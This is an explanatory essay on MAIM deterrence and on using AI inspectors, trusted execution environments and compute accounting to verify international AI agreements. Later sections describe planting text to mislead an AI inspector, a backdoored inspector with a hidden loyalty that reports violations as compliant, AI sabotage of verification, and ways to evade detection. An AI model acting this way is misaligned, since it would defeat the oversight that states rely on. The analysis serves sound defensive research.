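# AI-assisted verification as a basis for MAIM deterrence and AI agreements

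## What is MAIM, and what are AI inspections meant to add to it?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which any state that tries to gain dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on AI and national security. Most of the debate about the paper has concerned the threat of sabotage. The paper also briefly proposes that AI systems inspect a rival's datacenters, where companies train and run AI, and report only whether the rival is keeping to agreed limits.

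### Why states would sabotage each other

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a plain summary of the paper, explains that a state that builds such a system and keeps control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while a state that loses control would endanger every state, including itself. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

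The main worry behind MAIM is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the first state to get there could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and might then develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Recursion is therefore the paper's main example of a red line, an activity that triggers a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks's description of recursion as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, probably for months, in a way that rivals could notice and disrupt.

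AI companies are openly trying to get there. Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies have started training them to do the rest of the research. He put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default situation because it exists without anyone signing an agreement. States already have the motive and the means to disrupt one another's AI projects. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most labs is lax, that rivals could block the chip supply chain for months or years, and that fixing all this would slow down any state that tried.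 But "default" here describes states that spy on and disrupt one another without rules, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that rational states would escalate under those conditions. They recommend measures to make the situation more stable.

One of those measures is an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps that both sides understand, so that each can read how seriously the other takes a provocation. The steps in the paper run roughly as follows:

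1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with training data or with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for instance on a datacenter's cooling or on the power plant that feeds it.
4. Physical attacks on datacenters, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
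5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM's proponents call an attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They also want states to build datacenters far from cities, so that such an attack is less likely to grow into a general war.

The fourth step now has a partial precedent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI. It attributes the damage at a third site, in Bahrain, to debris from a nearby strike, though Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that site as a deliberate target. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes the attack as probably the first deliberate use of air strikes against datacenters in a conflict, and says the outages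 affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps. These were wartime strikes on commercial cloud sites, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. They are good evidence that a state can knock a datacenter offline with drones, but they offer little evidence about whether the threat of such strikes would deter anyone from building one.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which no nuclear power strikes first because the other would strike back. The two are only loosely similar, because MAD relies on retaliation, while under MAIM a state acts to disable a project even if no attack has taken place. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore requires neither an arsenal that can survive a first strike nor attribution, since a government that expects its training run to fail has a reason to hold back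 even if it will never learn who sabotaged it.

Prevention requires judging a project before it is finished, which retaliation mostly does not. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but from the outside it is hard to tell a datacenter that hosts a recursion from one that answers customers' questions, because both are large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

### The proposal for an AI inspector

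Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address this difficulty in the part of their paper on keeping MAIM stable. A state that intends to disable dangerous AI projects must first distinguish them from ordinary AI services, or it will attack harmless services by mistake. Espionage helps, but it misses things. The threat of sabotage also gives the state leverage to demand that a rival open its datacenters to inspection. The rival has some reason to agree, because an inspection that finds nothing dangerous protects its harmless facilities from attack.

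The obstacle to using human inspectors is that anyone who reads enough of a rival's code to judge a project also learns how it works, and may leak that knowledge by accident or on purpose. The authors therefore suggest having an AI examine code and commands on site. It would release either a report with the secrets removed or only a verdict, so that the other side might learn only whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models.

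*Superintelligence Strategy* calls AI inspections "speculative but increasingly plausible" and gives them only a short passage. In his post announcing the paper, Hendrycks is a little more specific. He mentions AIs that inspect code and output "single-bit compliance signals", suggests that such signals might make states much more willing to accept transparency, and urges technical work on them. One bit conveys a yes or no, so a daily verdict for a year comes to 365 bits, or less than 46 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. By comparison, the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The calculation for the verdicts assumes that nobody can get the inspector to send anything else, an engineering problem that the 2025 paper does not discuss.

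### Why inspections fail between states that want a deal

A state that intends to comply with an arms agreement may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches. Arming is expensive, and an agreement would save both sides the cost. Coe and Vaynman point out that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason such agreements are rare, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspections also reveal other information, which the state may want to keep secret.

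In each period of the model the first state can pay a cost $k$ to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability $\tau$, which rises as the first state opens itself to monitoring. The first state resists the temptation to cheat in secret only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W_n-V_p).$$

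The left side is what a state risks by cheating. $S$ is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. The bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it worked or because the monitor caught it, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is what a newly armed state could expect from a conflict ($W_n$) compared with what it gets as punishment ($V_p$), less the cost of trying. The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, $\tau_{min}$, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

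The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, $\tau_{max}$. The more the first state opens up, the more the watching state learns about where things are and how they work, and the better it may do if it attacks or arms in response. Above $\tau_{max}$, the watching state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. The first state foresees this and refuses to open that far. A deal with inspections is possible only when $\tau_{min}\le\tau_{max}$. When secrets leak quickly, no level of openness satisfies both limits, even though both governments would be better off with an agreement.

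If monitoring reveals compliance and nothing else, the maximum disappears, and in the model the two states always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is close to the best theoretical support an AI inspector could have, but it depends on assumptions that matter here. The monitor in the model can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, while a high rate would make a deal hard to sustain, since a state might comply and be punished anyway. Under MAIM that punishment could be an attack on a datacenter. The model also lets the watching state offer concessions in exchange for restraint. Daley (2026), who applies the same trade-off to AI in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful on this point, arguing that a state that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has no incentive to join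 a monitoring scheme, and that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none.

The trade-off is more severe when violations are hard to spot and when other secrets are kept nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers could count one another's battleships through spies and newspapers, and they agreed to limit them. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain objected because inspectors would have seen how far its military stocks had run down. The trade-off was worse for Iraq in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was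 trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003.

A datacenter looks bad on both counts. The same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next, and the code an inspector would need to read is among its owner's most valuable assets. Some sites also hold government secrets. Fortune reports that the US military runs some of its workloads on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for certain intelligence functions.

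One success in this history resembles the AI inspector. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round of talks, between 1985 and 1987, American negotiators asked for access to a single production facility. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. They understood that some violations might go undetected. Both governments came to regard the risk to their secrets as small, and they signed the treaty.

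The question "is this datacenter creating destabilizing models?" is much looser than the narrow physical question the sensor had to answer. A closer match in Coe and Vaynman's article is a third-party monitor that gets full access but discloses only whether the state complies. In principle this removes the trade-off entirely, but both sides have to trust the monitor. The watching state may suspect it of covering up violations, and the inspected state may suspect that its enemy has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. An AI inspector is a software version of such a monitor. It has no nationality, but both suspicions still apply because someone trained it and someone supplied the machine it runs on.

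Even with a trusted monitor, governments must decide how much checking is enough. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement, not a seismological one, about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley also warns that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets the inspecting side infer more about everything else. An AI able to find a well-hidden recursion in a rival's code could also interpret the rest of the code. Secrecy would then depend entirely on how tightly the parties can restrict what information leaves the inspection.

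### The way out of the standoff

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the standoff, in which states threaten each other's datacenters, to be temporary. They see it as a way to gain time, and envisage that it will be followed by a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. Verification would then be harder, because someone would have to confirm that the recursion is going at the agreed pace and on the agreed terms, rather than only that no recursion is under way. The parties would first need to settle the pace and terms in some detail.

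In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja restated the plan as a sequence. Deterrence begins with what each state can do alone, mainly spying and sabotage, and develops into international verification. They hope that MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for the "some years" this would take. The minimal version needs no new treaty, while the more stable versions include verification and enforcement, using tools such as AI-assisted datacenter inspections and checks on where chips are. They put deterrence first because they think states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong motive, and wanting to uphold deterrence gives them one. Once the systems exist, states could also enforce red lines that fall earlier than recursion, in case recursion itself moves too fast for anyone to react. Until then, they would have to decide whether to sabotage a rival based on espionage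 alone.

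## How could an AI inspect a rival's datacenter without revealing its secrets?

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not explain how an AI inspector would work. The closest thing to a blueprint is *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025), which proposes using an AI model as a trusted go-between for parties who do not trust each other. In this arrangement, called a Trusted Capable Model Environment, the model runs in a sealed environment, keeps no memory of what it has read, and can release only the kinds of output that the parties approved beforehand. One example in the paper is close to an arms inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords insecurely, and the company does not want to show anyone its systems. The two agree on a model and a question, and the model reads the code and the database and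 outputs only YES or NO.

### The inspection, step by step

Two governments would start by writing and signing an inspection plan. It would specify which model serves as the AI inspector, which files it may read, the exact wording of its instructions and the answers it may give. Much of the hard bargaining would happen at this stage, because a small change in the instructions can change the verdict.

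Both sides must also be able to inspect the model. Shumailov and colleagues accept that, on today's hardware, this limits their scheme to open models and open-source software, because nobody can properly check a program they aren't allowed to see.

The model then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Normally, whoever runs a computer can read everything in its memory. With a typical TEE, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key where no software can reach it. Cloud companies rent machines with TEEs to customers who don't want the machine's owner to see their data. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on the same idea, as Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

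A sealed box is little use if the wrong program is inside it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware showing which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the statement as

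$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}),$$

where $sk$ is the chip's secret key. The nonce is a random number that the checking side has just chosen, so that the operator cannot replay an old statement. Each government compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the signed plan. Duddu and He extend the method to the model's weights, the input and the answer, so that a verdict comes with evidence of which model produced it and from which files.

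The inspected state waits until this point to send in its code and logs, encrypted so that nobody outside the TEE can open them. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design in which the owner must first hand over a fingerprint of every file. If a file changes during the inspection, its fingerprint no longer matches and the inspection stops. This prevents a state from swapping files partway through, but the state could still submit harmless-looking files that its datacenter never runs.

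The last component is a short piece of fixed code between the model and the outside world. Rowstron's version blocks all output except four answers: true, false, unsure and error. When the session ends, the system discards whatever the model has read.

In 2026, developers released an open-source prototype of the whole procedure that runs on commercial TEE hardware. Both parties sign a plan in which each step is either a call to a named open model or a snippet of ordinary code. In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. The program checks that the question fits the signed rules, classifies the conversations and releases only totals for groups of at least three.

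The prototype includes an appeals process for false alarms. The idea is that if a flag is wrong, there must be some context that shows why. The flagged party has a fixed time to supply it, either as a small correction to the data or as a second question with different wording. For example, a second question could establish that the program mistook a product's internal name for a reference to a public figure. Appeals run inside the TEE, and a public log records each attempt, because a cheat could otherwise keep submitting slight variations until one passed. This process is less reassuring for an inspection of AI research, because a wrongly accused lab might have to persuade the same model that misjudged it, and the result of every appeal gives the other side a little more information.

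The prototype is still a demonstration. Nobody with a real interest in breaking it has tested it, and anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

### How much a verdict can leak

A weekly inspection with a one-bit verdict releases at most 52 bits a year through the official output. More generally, $K$ answers, each chosen from a list of $|A|$ possibilities, release at most $K\log_2|A|$ bits. Rowstron allows about 40 questions per session with four possible answers each, which caps the release at about 80 bits per session. As long as the filter works, the cap holds however the model behaves, even if someone has taken control of it.

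If the weekly inspection can also end in an error, there are three possible outcomes, and the annual limit rises to about 82 bits. One of Rowstron's sessions cannot release a whole 256-bit encryption key, but the cap alone would not prevent someone from extracting the key over four sessions. The parties therefore need a limit that covers the whole life of the agreement.

The number of bits an inspection reveals doesn't measure how valuable they are. "Did the new model's improvement come from this technique?" takes one bit to answer and might save a rival months of research, so the parties have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers. That creates a problem, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses. If the inspected state knows every test in advance, it can prepare to pass them while still cheating, but if the tests are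 secret, it can't tell whether they are being used to collect other information. One compromise is to keep the tests secret but run them inside an agreed program that limits what they can access. For instance, the program might let them run a model but not read its individual weights.

The 52-bit limit applies only to the official output. An observer can also learn from how long the computer takes, how much power it draws or which parts of its memory it uses. A stricter filter would not block these side channels. Duddu and He close one of them by making their model generate a fixed number of tokens (word fragments) every time, so that the running time does not reveal the length of the answer. They treat attacks on the TEE hardware as out of scope. An inspected state that monitors a machine in its own building mostly learns what it already knows, but it may also discover the inspecting state's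 secret tests. If the inspecting state can take these measurements, the inspected state's code is at risk.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also allows the inspector to output a report with the secrets removed, but this is much harder to make safe than a bare verdict. Duddu and He gave three small open models a private document inside a real TEE, then asked questions designed to extract names, places and dates. Without further protection, between 57% and 100% of the answers disclosed protected text, even though nobody had broken into the TEE. Extra training, plus a second model that checked and rewrote the answers, reduced this to about 1%. But they counted only the items that their software had marked as sensitive in advance. An AI lab's most valuable secret may be an idea, which could leak through a paraphrase that no such list would catch. A bare verdict is safer, though the inspecting state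 would not learn the reasons for it.

### Why not rely on cryptography?

Cryptographers already have ways to compute with data without revealing it. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only that result. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both rely mainly on mathematical assumptions for their security, which is much better than relying on a chip manufacturer's honesty.

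The cryptographic methods are slow. Duddu and He cite a multi-party computation system that needs about five minutes per token to run a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a 1,000-token analysis would take about three and a half days. Gloria Z reports that zero-knowledge proofs slow models down by several orders of magnitude. Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, adds less than 7% overhead.

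Even if both methods took less computation, they would still need the question stated as an exact calculation. They could check whether a training run used more than a set number of operations. But to check whether code is meant to automate AI research, they would have to run a model on it, and the cryptography would prove only that the model output "yes", not that this answer was correct. Human language is too imprecise to specify exactly what a correct answer would be, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that this makes their own guarantees heuristic.

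They also tried the opposite case, a precisely defined puzzle. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of random graphs obeyed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing code to do the checking. Models have improved enormously since, but it still seems sensible for an inspector to use ordinary code or cryptography for exact questions and keep the model for questions that need judgement.

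### Can both sides trust the machine?

Companies designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to keep out dishonest administrators and other customers on the same machine. In an arms inspection, the opponent may be a state that owns the building, can take the hardware apart and has influence over the company that made it. Gloria Z thinks such an opponent could fairly easily extract keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory.

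The track record of security hardware is also discouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. Software updates usually cannot fix hardware flaws, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

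The supplier problem is worse, because attestation depends on keys that the manufacturer creates. Anyone who controls those keys can forge a statement that a particular program is running, even without having the chip. According to Gloria Z, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hold these keys, and all three are American. China would have little reason to trust them to vouch for a machine that reads its most sensitive code, and the United States would have the same concern about a Chinese supplier. Some security chips have published open designs, but a government would still need to confirm that the finished chips match them. Baker and colleagues suggest taking random samples apart to check.

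They also describe a cruder arrangement that avoids much of the problem. The inspecting state supplies and operates a small cluster of computers inside a room that the inspected state controls. The inspecting state can trust the verdict because it chose the chips, and the inspected state doesn't have to trust them because it controls everything that leaves the room. It can block radio signals, search people leaving and monitor the single low-bandwidth connection that carries the verdict. Somebody might still bribe a guard, but states already run that risk in their own datacenters. This looks more credible between hostile governments than relying on a TEE alone, although it requires a secure building and a permanent staff.

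### Can both sides trust the model?

Attestation shows which model ran, but not whether the model's judgement is good. Rowstron provides some of the most relevant evidence on this, from an AI auditor that answered questions about the published code of 21 computer science papers. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the auditor correctly concluded every time that the code did not implement the paper. In an audit of Rowstron's own software, it found that the draft paper described a limit on questions but the code had none.

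Other questions gave less reliable results. Three of them concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete or was of production quality, so swapping the papers should not have changed the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers changed, mostly in borderline cases. Whether a datacenter is creating destabilizing models is closer to these questions than to the factual ones, so a treaty would have to split it into narrower questions, such as whether the code lets AI systems start training runs without human approval. The experiment was also easier than a real inspection, because the owners of the code were not trying to deceive anyone. It tested the auditor's judgement but not its secrecy, because Rowstron emulated the TEE and sent the code to an outside model.

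A state that wanted to cheat could plant text in its files to mislead the AI inspector, which can't avoid the text because it has to read the files. Rowstron's design tries to deter this by keeping a signed record of everything the inspector read, which could serve as evidence in court. This may work between companies with a contract, but it is weak between rival states, because no court could compel the losing state to comply and the inspected party holds the key to the detailed record.

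Using an open model makes this kind of cheating easier, because the inspected state can practise on an identical copy until it finds a method that works. One defence is to approve several models and pick one at random just before the inspection. Each side could also place its own secret filter in front of the model to look for manipulation, as long as the filter's output is as limited as the inspector's.

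Someone could also have given the model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally until it sees a particular signal and then report a violation as compliant. Limiting the model's output does not prevent this, because a false verdict takes only one bit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the countries design the model together, so that both can be confident nobody has tampered with it. It also warns that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a similar worry about using AI to review code at high-risk labs, because the AI might try to sabotage verification.

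Each state could instead bring its own model, but they would need a rule for disagreements. If one alarm is enough, the inspecting state can use its model to accuse the other side at any time. If both models must raise the alarm, the inspected state can use its model to block any accusation. A third model could break the tie, but the states would again need to find one they both trust.

Baker and colleagues include formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets an exact specification, among the ways to secure an inspection system. It is well suited to the output filter, which is short and has a precisely defined job. It can't prove that the model recognizes dangerous AI research, because nobody has an exact specification of what that means.

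### How close is a working inspector?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a medium feasibility rating to the general idea of an AI that works on secret data and releases only a harmless result. It estimates that this is one to four years away, and that a datacenter both sides trust is one to six years away.

Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with fixed tests and human auditors. Fixed tests are predictable, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on anything suspicious, but they remember what they see, so they might have to live in isolation. AI auditors can also follow up, and their operators can wipe the AI's memory afterwards. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI would be capable and reliable enough, so they based their detailed plans on fixed tests.

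Researchers have since built most of the parts separately. Rowstron's auditor can investigate real code and decide which files to open next. Duddu and He's system runs on real TEE hardware, and its attestations add less than 0.2% to the running time, though they tested it on models small enough to fit on a single AI chip. The open-source prototype adds signed plans and appeals. One to four years looks reasonable for the software. The hardware is further behind, because a government would want to see skilled attackers try to break it first. Baker and colleagues propose pilot programmes followed by attacks from top security teams, possibly including intelligence agencies. They cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but those partners were all cooperating.

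## What else must be verified for an AI agreement to hold?

An AI inspector can judge only what it receives. A state could give it the full and accurate code of a chatbot service while training a forbidden model on other chips in the same building, or in an undeclared one. The inspector would report compliance because the files it had read were compliant.

Baker and colleagues split the checking of an agreement into four tasks, which they apply to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Two tasks cover declared computing, which a party has reported for checking, and two cover undeclared computing.

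| Task | How a state could cheat | What an AI inspector adds |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared work is what the state claims | Submit code that its chips never ran | Little, because other evidence has to connect the files to the chips |
| Test whether declared work follows the rules | Declare the work honestly and hope that nobody spots the breach | A great deal, because this often takes judgement |
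| Account for all use of known datacenters | Run a secret job on declared chips | Some help in interpreting records and measurements that other devices collect |
| Find hidden datacenters | Build one and keep it secret | Nothing on site, though AI can help analysts search satellite images |

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so an agreement is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose an AI inspector spots 99% of violations in the code it reads, but spies would find a hidden datacenter only 40% of the time. The state would build the hidden datacenter, and raising the inspector's detection rate to 99.9% would not make the state any more likely to get caught. A state could also combine small violations, using some spare time on declared chips along with a few hidden chips.

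### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks by itself, and using them together would provide backup if one failed. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), lists ten methods, grouped by the cooperation they need. A state can use five of them on its own, including satellite imagery and customs records. Three are inspections that need the other side's permission, and two depend on specially designed chips. The paper also describes how a state could evade detection, for example by putting a datacenter inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or by pumping the heat into a large body of water.

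The first of the six layers uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip could sign a record of the code and data each job used and the model it produced. A stricter version of the chip would not run without a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden datacenter useless. This layer could eventually give the most precise evidence, but it is the furthest from ready because of the hardware security flaws described earlier.

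Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between servers or chips, so verifiers can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing datacenters. Tapping all the traffic between chips is harder, because manufacturers would have to redesign hardware they often package with the chips.

Analog sensors measure things like a chip's power use and temperature. Computers that the inspecting state trusts would rerun random pieces of the declared work to check that the results match, then calculate how much power the whole job should have taken. The sensors are simple and could go into existing buildings. However, the method is imprecise, and a state might be able to forge convincing records of a training run that never happened.

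The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes offer employees protection and rewards for reporting violations, and can include regular in-person meetings so that a government cannot simply cut off contact. In interviews, employees who are hiding something may contradict one another. National intelligence agencies can use spies and hacking without the other side's cooperation. States could start all three soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be, because a government might confine knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group.

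Large AI projects now involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Automation will reduce these numbers, and an intelligence recursion may involve the fewest people. People would still build and maintain the datacenters, but they may not know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AIs that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government would then need somebody to remove that training, and that person could reveal the violation.

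### A design for existing datacenters

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes how rival states could connect declared files to real chips without waiting for new ones. The design works as follows:

1. Network taps sit on the cables that link a group of AI servers to the outside. They compute hashes (short fingerprints) of the traffic and send only these to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself.
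2. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must bring the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own datacenter. If the data is missing or has a different hash, it fails the check.
3. At least three sets of computers in the room rerun the work. The inspected state trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They then check whether the work was allowed, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

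An AI inspector would work in the audit room on data that the hashes match to the cable traffic. The two states would need to agree only on simple parts that both can examine, such as the glass splitters that send each side the same signal. They would not need a chip that both trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible to make. Cankaya wants the additions to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

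Random sampling keeps the amount of checking manageable. If a fraction $p$ of the jobs break the rules and the states check $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Running 3,000 checks gives a 95% chance of catching a state that breaks the rules in one job in a thousand. The total number of jobs hardly matters, so a very large datacenter needs no more checks than a small one.

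The formula assumes that every check of a bad job reveals the violation. This is reasonable when checking whether a calculation gives the same result twice, but optimistic when an AI inspector has to judge what the work was for. If the inspector recognized only half of the violations, the states would need about 6,000 checks for the same confidence. If it also wrongly flagged one permitted job in a thousand, each audit would produce about six false alarms. More sampling would not help if the inspected state had found a disguise that the inspector could never detect. But because the records remain available, a better inspector could re-examine them years later, so a cheating state would have to hide its violations from future models as well as current ones.

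The design is a draft, and parts of it do not exist yet. It is better suited to running finished models than to training them, because a training run can spread over a whole cluster and send enormous amounts of data between chips. The states would also have to prevent anyone from sending data around the taps by radio or through the power lines.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral datacenter instead of a separate audit room at each site. The parties would build, maintain and guard it together, and use it to run secret tests on one another's data. One shared building is easier to guard than hundreds of rooms, but sensitive data would have to travel to it, at least in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on datacenter computing were not verifiable in 2025 but could become verifiable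 with five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices within months, but that new security features on chips would take several years to spread.

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that declared work adds up to everything the known chips could have done. For example, a datacenter with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 68 million of those hours, the other 4 million, or about 5.6%, are unexplained.

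Those hours may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle. Power readings can help show whether the chips were idle. A cheater could also hide a secret job inside the confirmed hours by claiming that permitted work took longer than it did, so inspectors need to know how fast each declared job should run. AI could help with these checks. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of Claude used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

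To see how much the gap matters, suppose each chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations then needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times3{,}600}\approx 69\text{ million chip-hours}.$$

A state that secretly used the whole gap every month would need about 17 months to finish. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would take less than two months, so the same accounting error could be tolerable under one limit but disastrous under a lower one. These times are close to a worst case because they assume the state uses the missing hours efficiently. Hours scattered across thousands of chips are less useful than the same number of hours from 5,600 chips running continuously.

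Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $10^{25}$ in two years, and the state could use the gaps to train it in under two months instead of 17. To keep holding back the same level of ability, a limit would have to fall threefold each year, and the accounting would have to become three times as precise each year to enforce it. The estimate also predates much of the recent automation of AI research, which could make computing needs fall faster.

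Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot permanently prevent a given AI ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap to develop.

### What if AI needs fewer chips, or spreads them out?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI inspections would still help if AI development came to need less centralization or computing. This is partly right. Copies of an AI inspector could cover hundreds of small sites, which would be very difficult with human experts, and the inspector can read code for a small training run as easily as for a large one. Harack and colleagues lend the claim some support, because they think verification could work within a few years even assuming that developers can spread training over many datacenters with little loss of efficiency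 and that algorithms improve quickly. But under those assumptions, their plans have to cover small datacenters as well as large ones.

Someone would have to find each of those sites and then provide it with guards and trusted equipment. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a run of $10^{24}$ operations in about a month.

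Satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites become less useful as the sites get smaller, but tracking chips from the factory onwards and whistleblowers would still help. If developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary home computers, Baker and colleagues expect the methods that monitor AI chips to fail, leaving mainly methods that rely on people. AI inspections could therefore work for AI development spread over many declared sites, but would do little about sites that nobody has found.

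### Which rules need an AI inspector?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team shows one way to combine these pieces. The United States and China would lead a halt to superintelligence development, and other countries would join. The two governments would control an executive council, and a technical body would do the daily work of verification.

Much of the draft depends on counting chips and operations:

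- States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. They would update their register of these clusters at least every 90 days.
- The technical body would track new chips from the factory and approve every transfer.
- Training above $10^{24}$ operations would be illegal. Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval, and smaller runs would not.
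- For models that already exist, the limit on further training would be $10^{23}$ operations.

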